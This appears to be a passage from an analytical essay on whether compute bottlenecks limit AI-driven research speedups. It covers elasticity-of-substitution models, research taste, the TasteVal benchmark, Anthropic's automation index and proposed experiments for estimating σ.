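For small changes, 1% more code speeds up research by a third of a percent in all four versions. The versions differ only once code is abundant, so a study of modest productivity gains can't distinguish them. Two of them give the same 1.84x speedup but have different bottlenecks. In one, code easily substitutes for compute in experiments, and the company ends up short of ideas. In the other, code easily substitutes for ideas in thinking, so the company ends up short of compute, and extra compute is worth three times as much as in the first.

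METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a flat model (2026) with two inputs, code and everything else researchers produce, with code weighted by the share of time researchers spend coding. If coding takes half of their time and they produce eight times as much code, research goes 2.83 times as fast when σ is 1. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that other values of σ barely change this. At σ = 0.5, researchers would move hours out of coding, so each remaining coding hour would have to be about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code, but research would still go 2.7 times as fast. The result changes little because METR starts from the amount of code, which already reflects how researchers moved their hours. It doesn't help with forecasts that start from how fast an AI codes. The model also includes compute in "everything else", so it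 can't be used to predict when compute will run short.

### Davidson's framework and its successors

Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023), also known as the Full Takeoff Model, applied nesting to AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises how it works. Davidson split software and hardware R&D into many tasks. He estimated how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI would need to do 20% of them, and how much to do all of them. The share of tasks automated, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments together determine the research input. That input improves software, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find.

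For software research, the model has the same structure as the earlier three-input one, except that σ can differ between the two levels. The next table fixes σ between cognitive tasks at 0.5 and varies σ between thinking and experiments. As before, AI labour is 900 times the staff and experiments start with half the budget. These values are illustrative, not Davidson's own.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Increase in cognitive work | Research speed, outer σ = 0.5 | Research speed, outer σ = 0.87 |
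|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 92x | 2.0x | 6.5x |
| 99% | 841x | 2.0x | 12x |

The framework has no separate stage for coding. If coding is half of all cognitive tasks, automating it completely speeds up research by less than a factor of two at either value of the outer σ (top row). The outer σ matters much more for the tasks automated later. Going from 90% to 99% automation adds almost nothing to research speed when σ is 0.5, but nearly doubles it when σ is 0.87.

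Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the same structure for the whole economy, with AI gradually taking over tasks inside a labour composite that combines with capital. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* keeps only the outer level. Its two inputs are cognitive labour, which grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, and a constant amount of experiment compute. The AI Futures Project objects that this treats every improvement in AI as extra parallel workers, so an AI with much better judgement counts as a larger number of ordinary researchers, who soon run out of compute.

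### Coding, compute and taste

The AI Futures Project instead separates coding from research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its model has three levels. The innermost combines the work on all coding tasks into coding labour C:

C = [∫(hᵢ + ηᵢ·kᵢ)^(−2) di]^(−1/2)

For each task i, hᵢ is the number of human coders and kᵢ the compute that runs AI coders. ηᵢ is how much coding a unit of that compute does, and it is zero until AI can do the task at all. The exponent of −2 means that σ is ⅓, so coding tasks are strong complements. The middle level combines coding labour and experiment compute into experiment throughput Q:

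Q = [a·(E^0.65)^ρ + (1−a)·(C^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

This gives a σ of about 0.87, close to the value behind the example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The powers of 0.5 and 0.65 are penalties for working in parallel, so 100 times the coding labour counts as only ten times as much. Finally, taste multiplies the result:

research effort = taste × Q

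The model's 90% interval for how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2.0x to 201x, so this ceiling is very uncertain. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 20x. The next table uses each of these ceilings to set the weight a, and measures speed relative to a company without AI coders.

| Ceiling with unlimited coding | 2 times the coding labour | 32 times | 1,000 times |
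|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.04x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 20x | 1.1x | 1.8x | 2.9x |
| 201x | 1.2x | 2.5x | 5.5x |

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gives a median estimate that AI doubles coding labour today. The 32-fold increase comes from the median case of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 version, when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. At that point the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. By these formulas, full automation of coding alone makes research 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast. The ceilings differ a hundredfold but matter little at this stage, because even 32 times the coding labour leaves a company far below a high ceiling.

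The group's earlier AI 2027 timelines model had labour as its only input, and adding experiment compute made the median date for a superhuman coder about a year later. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, notes that the model leaves out the possibility that a company with vast amounts of labour could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand has 3.7, which Lifland raised to 4 in August 2026. AI replaces everyone whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after this replacement. An AI that matches the median researcher raises the average by only about 12%, since half the staff were already better. An AI that matches the best in a thousand raises it 3.4-fold, more than full automation of coding gives in any row of the table. Averaging probably understates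 the influence of the best people, who often choose directions for everyone else.

In Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches median taste when it has multiplied coding labour by roughly 100. With a 20x ceiling, coding then contributes 2.1x and taste 1.1x, so research goes about 2.4 times as fast. If AI had the taste of the best researcher in a thousand, research would go about 7 times as fast.

Taste also feeds back on itself, because better software produces AI with better taste. In the median case of the December 2025 version, each doubling of software efficiency requires 0.315 doublings of research effort to keep progress at the same pace, but better taste supplies only 0.248. If nothing else improved, each doubling of research speed would therefore take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last, which the group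 calls a taste-only singularity. The August version also simulates the training run needed before a better algorithm can improve any model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops the distinction between coding and taste, and finds that the group's conclusions about dates are fairly robust to such simplifications. If computing power and algorithms keep growing at current rates, it predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, even without automated taste. The nesting may therefore matter little for when automation arrives, but it matters a lot for how fast a company could progress with its existing computers.

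### How taste gets more from the same compute

Better choices of experiments make each one more valuable, while more code adds to an input that is already plentiful. In the formula, doubling a company's research taste raises a 20x ceiling to 40x. Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would have a similar effect.

There are several ways to save compute, and a team could estimate the savings from each using its own logs. The figures below are illustrative.

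| Route | Example | Results per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller runs | Half of the experiments work just as well at a quarter of the size | 1.6x |
| Early stopping | Half of the runs are hopeless, and show it after 30% of their time | 1.5x |
| Fewer failed runs | Failures fall from 20% of runs to 5% | 1.2x |
| Better choice of experiments | One experiment in five leads to an improvement instead of one in ten | 2x |

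Multiplied together, these would give almost 6x, but they overlap, since a team that chooses better experiments has fewer hopeless ones to stop. Smaller runs can also miss algorithms that help only at large scale.

Preventing failed runs and writing faster training code both depend largely on careful coding. Faster training code already raised the ceiling in the four-step project, so better AI coders could raise it too. A model that completely separates coding from taste leaves out this effect.

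The gains from choosing experiments better can also have a limit. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft of an earlier takeoff simulation, defines a team with taste T as one that draws T experiments at random from a pool and runs the one with the highest expected gain for the researchers' time. Suppose one experiment in ten is worth 10 units and the rest are worth 1. A team with a taste of 1 gets 1.9 units per experiment on average, a taste of 2 gives 2.7, and a taste of 10 gives 6.9. No team can get more than 10, because the pool contains nothing better. For taste to increase gains without limit, it therefore has to include inventing better experiments as well as picking from the existing ones.

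### TasteVal

Until October 2026, forecasters set their parameters for AI taste mostly by judgement. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research measured one part of AI taste, the skill of designing experiments and interpreting their results when someone else has chosen the problem.

The test includes eight new tasks, such as fine-tuning models and choosing pre-training data. One published example is to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to train a small model. The AI under test may only describe experiments. A separate AI coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The AI's own thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

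Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coder and budgets as the AI but had no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much compute two researchers need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reaches in 20, the AI has a multiplier of 2x.

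Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03x. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so giving Opus 5.5 the experts' budget might widen its lead.

A second measure compares only final scores, not how quickly each researcher reached them. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can diverge when an expert's score barely rises in the last hours of a run. An AI that finishes slightly ahead may then have passed the expert's final score much earlier, which gives it a large compute multiplier for a small improvement.

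The models were still worse than the best experts at some habits that save compute. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea midway and usually cancelled only when it found a bug.

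None of the 540 official AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the human submissions, contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most of the stronger AI submissions combined published methods. This shows taste in choosing from a known pool, so we can't tell from it whether AI taste would keep improving once the pool runs out of good experiments.

Real research is also messier than these tasks, which come with a quick and reliable score. Withholding the scoring method on four tasks lowered Opus 5.0's multiplier from 1.12x to 0.54x, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this harder version, so comparing the AI with them is unfair to the AI. Separating the AI researcher from the coder seems to have done little harm, because Opus 4.8 scored 0.84x with the split and 0.80x when it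 did both jobs.

More thinking probably helped as well. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. Based on their cost figures, the extra thinking cost very roughly $140 per attempt. Another 38% of H100 time would have cost about $38, so renting the chip for longer would be cheaper at this scale. Frontier experiments use far more than one chip, and there the same thinking could save many times what it costs.

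### Does taste really multiply?

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model. With Kokotajlo's settings, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. The compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using 4.6 points instead raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

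The substitution treats a multiplier on compute as a multiplier on research effort. In the group's formula, doubling taste doubles research effort, but doubling experiment compute raises it only 1.57-fold, even with unlimited coding, because compute is raised to the power of 0.65. If a 2x compute multiplier has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, research effort doubles every 7.1 points, hardly faster than Kokotajlo already assumed. The multiplier could help more than extra chips would, since TasteVal measures time saved on a chain of dependent experiments, which more chips can't shorten. Much of the difference between a modest update and a dramatic one therefore depends on whether the 0.65 applies.

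They also extend the model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in which better AI speeds up research only by making inference compute more productive. They add taste, through which better AI also makes experiment compute more productive. In a fully automated company, progress would then sustain itself for most plausible parameter values. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress wouldn't sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

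All of this assumes that taste multiplies throughput. Taste could instead be one more task that complements the others, so that a company with good taste and few computers would soon hit a limit. Or it could be a substitute for compute, if a company with poor taste can compensate by trying everything. The three possibilities imply different results when two researchers, one with twice the other's taste, have equal compute budgets and both budgets change by the same amount.

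| Compute budget | Taste multiplies | Taste is a complement (σ = 0.5) | Taste is a substitute (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.0x | 1.1x | 1.6x |
| As today | 2.0x | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| 4 times | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 16 times | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.2x |

The numbers show how much more the better researcher achieves, with equal weights on taste and compute in the last two columns. This advantage is the same at every budget if taste multiplies throughput, grows with the budget if taste and compute are complements, and shrinks if they are substitutes. Repeating TasteVal with budgets of 10, 40 and 160 hours would therefore directly test which of these holds. Replacing the coder with a slower or weaker one would test whether taste also multiplies the contribution of coding. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing the budget or the coder can change both the multipliers and how fast they grow.

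If taste multiplied throughput, an AI's lead in final results should grow in step with its compute multiplier. The two measures grew at about the same rate before December 2025, but the compute multiplier has since grown nearly five times as fast, which suggests that taste doesn't simply multiply throughput. Treating taste as a complement to compute doesn't explain this either, because both measures would then level off at about 2x. The pattern fits better if taste multiplies only the compute and another input, such as the coder's skill or the supply of known methods, also limits the result. Suppose this input is a complement with equal weight and σ = 0.5. A researcher with ten times the expert's taste would then have a compute multiplier of 10x but do only 1.8 times as well as the expert. A researcher with a hundred times the taste would have a multiplier of 100x and do about twice as well.

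This is only weak evidence that taste doesn't multiply the whole of throughput, because test scores don't measure research output. Halving a model's remaining error may be worth far more or far less than the score suggests. A better test would measure how much each researcher's experiments improved training efficiency, which is what companies ultimately want, and check whether the best researchers kept the same lead after their teams gained or lost compute. AI companies probably have the records to do this, and the result would be better evidence about the ceiling than another year of benchmark scores.

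## Measuring the automated share and the dependence between tasks

The speedups and ceilings above depend on assumed values of the automated share α and the elasticity of substitution σ. Researchers have tried to measure α using task lists and task lengths, and σ using data from AI companies, scientific teams and whole economies.

### Task lists and Anthropic's index

Measuring α directly requires a list of research tasks. Economists usually take such lists from O*NET, but the O*NET job closest to AI researcher has only 15 tasks, most of them very broad. The first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

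Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks is much finer. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It took particular care with tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. It rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI describes these ratings as quite subjective.

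Anthropic adopted this scale for its own index. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), divided the company's model research into 378 task categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Claude models then rated how far AI had automated each category. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

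Which of these numbers is α depends on the level at which AI counts as able to do a task:

| Lowest level that counts as automated | α in August 2026 | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 and no limit on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous (5) | 0% | 1x |
| Leads (4) | 26% | 1.8x |
| Collaborates (3) | Over 90% | Over 100x |

None of these levels fits the models well, because the models assume that people spend no time on an automated task. A better measure of α would be the share of human time that AI saves. Suppose supervising a task that Claude leads takes a fifth of the original time, a task on which it collaborates takes 60%, and the rest take as long as before. Then people spend 54% of the original hours, α is 46%, and the ceiling is 3.5x. If the tasks Claude leads instead take half of the original time and those on which it collaborates take 90%, α is 19% and the ceiling is 1.5x. Anthropic could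 replace these guesses with measurements by timing people on a sample of tasks with and without Claude.

The index may also exaggerate how suddenly AI improved. A category moves from level 3 to level 4 in one step, so a small improvement in Claude can shift a lot of staff time into the "leads" group if many tasks were close to the boundary. Claude also graded work that Claude had done. The ratings aren't necessarily too high as a result, but outsiders can't check them. Tadepalli wanted to use the index to estimate α but couldn't, because Anthropic had published only the totals, not the tasks or their ratings.

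OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests AI agents on a much longer list. The agents have to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the work is divided into 8,316 separately graded requirements, about 400 per paper. Some concern the code, others whether the experiments ran and whether the results match. The papers' original authors helped write the requirements, and the score weights them by importance instead of time. When OpenAI released the test, the best agent scored about 21%. This score is closer to a measurement than a rating is, because the agent had to do the work. But someone reproducing a paper already has the idea and the experimental plan, so PaperBench gives no weight to choosing either, and its score is an automated share of implementation rather than of research.

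### How the weights change the answer

A small project with invented numbers shows how much the automated share depends on the weights. Staff cost $200 an hour, and the experiments need $40,000 of computer time. AI can write the code and the report, and people do the rest.

| Research task | Staff hours | Cost including compute | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | 10 | $2,000 | No |
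| Writing code | 50 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Running experiments | 10 | $42,000 | No |
| Analysing results | 20 | $4,000 | No |
| Writing up | 10 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Whole project | 100 | $60,000 | |

α is 60% by staff time, 40% by number of tasks and 20% by cost. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the list. If we split writing code into four tasks, AI can do five tasks out of eight, and the 40% becomes 63% although nothing about the project has changed.

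Staff time is the right weight for Tadepalli's formula, which describes how people and AI divide up the thinking. But it gives experiments a weight of only 10% here, for the hours someone spends watching the runs, even though they make up 70% of the cost. If AI could do all five tasks, including watching the runs, α measured by staff time would reach 100%, yet the company would still need $40,000 of computer time for every project.

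A model can use both staff-time and budget weights if each goes in the right place. If 60% of staff time is automated, cognitive work can increase at most 6.25-fold at σ = 0.5. Compute takes two thirds of the budget, so with a fixed stock of computers and the same σ between thinking and experiments, research at that ceiling goes about 1.4 times as fast. Raising α to 100% would increase this only to 1.5 times. An index weighted by staff time, such as Anthropic's, could therefore rise from 26% to 100% and we would still learn little about research speed, unless we also knew the experiments' share of the budget.

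Weights also change as automation proceeds. Suppose people spend 50 of every 100 hours on coding, then AI takes it over and leaves them five hours of supervision. With the old weights, AI leads half of the work. If the company measures staff time again, coding takes 5 of 55 hours, so AI leads only 9% of the work. An index with updated weights can fall because automation succeeded. Fixed weights avoid this, but they gradually stop matching how people spend their time.

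This is probably already happening. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers an Anthropic study in which setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These tasks barely existed when people wrote their own code. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because AI changes what work a company does. That seems too harsh when a measure's weights and task list are both published, but Anthropic hasn't published both for its measure.

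Weighting by importance would probably give a lower α than weighting by time. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Those contributions may take few hours, so an AI could lead the work that takes up most of the company's staff time before it made any of them.

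### From task lengths to the automated share

Tadepalli avoids task lists by using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If we know the horizon and how research hours are divided among tasks of different lengths, we can work out the share of hours spent on tasks that AI can do.

He makes four assumptions:

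- The time a human expert needs is a complete measure of a task's difficulty.
- An AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.
- Each task counts in proportion to its length, so one eight-hour task weighs as much as eight one-hour tasks.
- Above some length h₀, the distribution of hours has a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls as a fixed power of T.

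With h for the AI's horizon, the share of work left to people is then

1 − α = (share of hours in tasks longer than h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−k)

where k is the tail index. A large k means that very long tasks make up little of the work. Doubling h multiplies the human share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k = 1.31, so each doubling leaves 40% of the remaining work to people and automates the other 60%, whatever the horizon was before.

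METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the human share would shrink by about 92% a year. But part of the growth in the horizon came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better algorithms. By that estimate, the human share would shrink by about 69% a year if a company's compute stopped growing.

His estimate of k comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite that skilled people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, the value he uses for h₀. Those 15 tasks account for 74% of the suite's hours, so a four-hour horizon corresponds to an α of 26%, which is also Anthropic's figure. The next table starts from these values and uses the lowest, middle and highest values of k he considers.

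| Tail index k | Data behind it | Remaining work automated by each doubling | Human share at a 32-hour horizon | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | METR tasks longer than one hour | 30% | 25% | 16x |
| 1.31 | METR tasks longer than four hours | 60% | 5% | 420x |
| 1.87 | Open-source coding issues longer than four hours | 73% | 1.5% | 4,400x |

The first two rows use the same test suite and differ only in where the tail starts. If the hours followed a Pareto distribution from one hour upwards, the two estimates of k should be about equal. They aren't, and k rises steadily as the threshold goes from one hour to two and then to four. The Pareto shape may begin only at four hours, or the suite may have too few long tasks, which would make the tail look thinner than it is.

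There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. The longest task with a measured time took 18.5 hours. METR put 31 tasks at eight hours or more, but Tadepalli used only the five with measured times and dropped the 26 that had only estimates. If we add those 26 back at just over eight hours each, a rough bound from his figures implies that raising the horizon from four hours to eight would automate less than a quarter of the remaining work. His 96 tasks give about half, and the fitted curve gives 60%. He had a reason to leave the 26 tasks out, since their lengths are only estimates, but leaving them out pushes k up.

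The other datasets don't fix this. The coding issues came from a METR study that asked developers to supply issues of at most two hours, which excludes longer ones by design. GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives a similar 1.34, but the task writers reported the lengths themselves, and the fit weights by number of tasks instead of hours.

More long tasks would improve the estimate of k. The assumption that length is the same as difficulty is a deeper problem, because some of the hardest research tasks are short. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide which of two ideas deserves a month of computer time, and Tadepalli's rule implies that AI has been able to make that decision for years.

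The second weak assumption is that METR's suite resembles AI research. METR scores its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, such as vague goals or a need for outside context. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than eight. METR notes that real work lacks the suite's automatic scoring and clearly defined scope. An AI that completes a tidy eight-hour task half of the time may fail more often on a messy one of the same length.

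Defining the horizon by a stricter success rate than 50%, such as 80%, gives a shorter horizon and therefore a lower α today, but METR found that the two horizons double at the same rate. The speed of automation in Tadepalli's model is therefore more trustworthy than any value of α for a particular month, and his conclusions depend only on the speed.

### What the estimates of σ measure

Several values of σ have been published, but they describe different inputs. Tadepalli needs the elasticity between AI labour and human researchers across research tasks, and he states that no estimate of it exists. The model with experiments also needs an elasticity between thinking and experiment compute, which only Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate from AI companies.

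Their method uses prices. A company that minimises its costs buys more of whatever becomes cheaper, and with a CES function its mix of inputs follows

compute per researcher = constant × (researcher's wage / price of compute)^σ

If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company uses 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how this ratio changed with relative prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) with all research compute as the input, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) with near-frontier experiments as the input. A CES function doesn't allow a negative σ, but zero is well within the margin of error of the second estimate.

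So if relative wages had doubled, the same companies would have used six times as much compute per researcher in one case, or run the same number of near-frontier experiments per researcher in the other. With equal starting shares, the formula implies that 100 times as much thinking makes research 35 times as fast in the first case and no faster in the second.

The two results are less contradictory than they look, because they measure the compute input differently and the two prices moved in opposite directions. Calculations became much cheaper over the decade, and companies bought far more of them per researcher, which suggests that compute easily substitutes for researchers. But the largest training runs grew faster than chips improved, so an experiment at 1% of frontier size became more expensive. If companies still ran about as many of these experiments per researcher, it looks as if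 nothing could replace them. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and name as one weakness that it's unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs. The two versions differ on this question, so the price data can't settle it.

During these years, researchers also learned that larger models work predictably better, and investors became willing to pay for them. Both changes would lead a company to buy more compute per researcher even at constant prices, and a regression on prices would wrongly attribute part of that increase to substitution. Four companies over eleven years provide little data for separating the effects of these changes from the effect of prices.

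*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, 2019) uses far more data, but addresses a different question. It compares how often other researchers cited people's work when they worked alone and in teams, using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual scores, which corresponds to θ = −1. The weaker member's score largely determines this mean, which is 1.8 for scores of 10 and 1, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5.

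This is good evidence that the contributions of different researchers are complements, and the pattern holds across many fields. It is not evidence about compute, because a team member with a low score does part of the work badly, whereas a shortage of compute means doing fewer experiments well. People also choose their teammates, and teammates tend to have similar scores, so the data provide little evidence about a team where one contributor is a hundred times as productive as the rest.

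The remaining values come from economy-wide models, which draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in industries such as manufacturing or in whole economies.

| Source | σ | What substitutes for what |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, all research compute | 2.58 | Computer time for researchers at AI companies |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | About 0 | Large experiments for researchers at AI companies |
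| Ahmadpoor and Jones | About 0.5 | One team member's ability for another's |
| Davidson's compute-centric framework | 0.67 | Tasks in an economic model |
| GATE | 0.61 (range 0.17 to 0.83) | Tasks in an economic model |
| Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the transition to AGI* | 0.5 | Tasks in an economic model |

The last three agree well, but they aren't three independent measurements, since all rely on the same kind of economic data.

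Davidson's objection to extrapolating such estimates across several orders of magnitude is a strong reason not to trust them, but there are others. Economists usually estimate how firms adjust with the methods they already have, but researchers with plenty of time can invent methods that need less computing, which would make the borrowed σ too low. On the other hand, an economy can substitute in ways that a single company can't. If machines become cheap, consumers can buy more of the goods that machines make, so capital replaces labour even if no factory changes how it works. An AI company can't respond to a shortage of experiments by switching to a product that needs none, so the borrowed σ would be too high.

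GATE's defenders can reply that its wide range already allows for much of this, and that an imperfect estimate is better than a guess. This supports 0.61 as a starting value for σ, but it is a weaker defense of the 0.83 upper limit, because the objection is that the right σ might be anywhere, including above 1. Rejecting the borrowed estimates also doesn't show that substitution is easy. It leaves a forecaster with the views of AI researchers and two opposite results from four companies.

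### Where the formula starts

Even an exact value of σ wouldn't determine the ceiling, which also depends on the experiments' starting share. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to the assumption in Davidson's example that thinking and compute matter equally today. The ratio between them has changed enormously, and a CES function allows equal shares at only one ratio.

If σ = 0.5 and thinking and experiments have equal shares today, unlimited thinking makes research at most twice as fast. If the shares were instead equal in some earlier year, when companies had a hundredth of today's compute for each unit of thinking, then with the same σ experiments would have only a 1% share today, and the ceiling would be about 100x. With this σ, a forecaster who assumes that the shares are equal in the year of the forecast will get 2x no matter which year that is.

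One reply is that the starting share can be measured from spending, because it equals the experiments' share of the research budget if a company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would leave up to two thirds for compute. With a starting share of two thirds and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.5x, lower than in Davidson's example. Even if companies don't choose the cheapest mix, their spending still shows what they believe an extra chip or researcher is worth.

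The weak point of this reply is that AI companies can't always buy as many chips as they want at the going price. A company that is short of chips would gain more from another chip than the chip's price, so the experiments' true share is higher than their share of spending. The same is true of researchers whom no salary can attract. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, as Davidson proposes, would make the choice of year matter less, but it helps only if near-frontier experiments are the right input.

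The starting share also affects what we can infer from experts' guesses. Anthropic has stated that its staff productivity gain was roughly 4x at the time, and that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that 5x faster labour would double progress, and suggests that the figure would be around 8x under the AI Futures Project's model. Each claim implies a value of σ once we pick a starting share for experiments and hold compute fixed.

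| Speedup of labour needed to double research speed | Implied σ if experiments start at one third | At one half | At two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (Redwood Research) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| 8x (AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands it) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| 40x (Anthropic) | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

If experiments start at a third, all three claims imply nearly the same σ, and the values for 5x and 40x differ by only a few hundredths. This happens because huge increases in thinking barely change the result near a ceiling. If experiments start at two thirds, the implied values range from fairly strong complements to easy substitutes. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's "overall progress" may include gains from larger computers. In that case, algorithmic research would have to speed up more than twofold, and the implied σ would be higher.

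### Experiments that could settle σ

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would remove the main problem with the price data, because a team would get more compute by chance and not because its managers had found a promising direction. The team's output could be measured as its improvement in training efficiency over a few months.

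The most informative test is whether extra compute helps more in teams that already have more thinking labor. The next table shows what the formula predicts for four groups of teams, assuming equal starting shares and tenfold increases.

| σ | Ten times the thinking | Ten times the compute | Both | Gain from compute for teams that already have ten times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 10x | 10x |
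| 0.5 | 1.8x | 1.8x | 10x | 5.5x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 3.2x | 10x | 3.2x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 4.6x | 10x | 2.2x |

Compute is worth more to a team with plenty of thinking if thinking and compute are complements, and less if they are substitutes. Tenfold changes are needed to tell clearly which is the case. If a company only doubled the thinking, research would be 1.33 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at σ = 1, and ordinary differences between teams would hide that gap.

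Few companies would randomly give a team ten times its usual compute, and hiring ten times the staff for an experiment is impractical. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the full experiment is expensive and propose using AI labour in place of human labour. This makes tenfold increases in labour affordable but changes what the experiment measures. If AI agents can do only some of the cognitive tasks, adding more agents will soon stop helping, and the result will look like a low σ between thinking and compute even though the shortage is of human judgement. A company could check for this by giving some teams extra people. If extra people help where extra agents don't, the shortage is of people rather than compute.

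The cheapest proposal is a survey. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. The third question matters because teams that double everything don't usually double their progress. Suppose a manager answers 1.2x, 1.2x and 1.7x. The 1.7x implies that some of the extra work duplicates other work. Correcting for this gives a σ of about 0.34, while ignoring the third answer gives about 0.24. Managers' answers are guesses about situations they haven't experienced, so a survey is best for showing whether different companies, or pretraining and post-training teams within one company, think they face the same bottleneck.

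Some of the relevant evidence may already exist in METR's review of Anthropic, which looked at whether bottlenecks would stop progress from accelerating further. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would do so, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

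## What faster steps have done to research as a whole

Until a company runs such experiments, the best check on the models is the record of 2025 and 2026. If research tasks are complements, very large gains on single steps should produce a much smaller gain overall. The published figures fit that pattern, but several kinds of slow step would produce it, so the figures alone don't show that computer time is the bottleneck.

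### Faster steps inside AI companies

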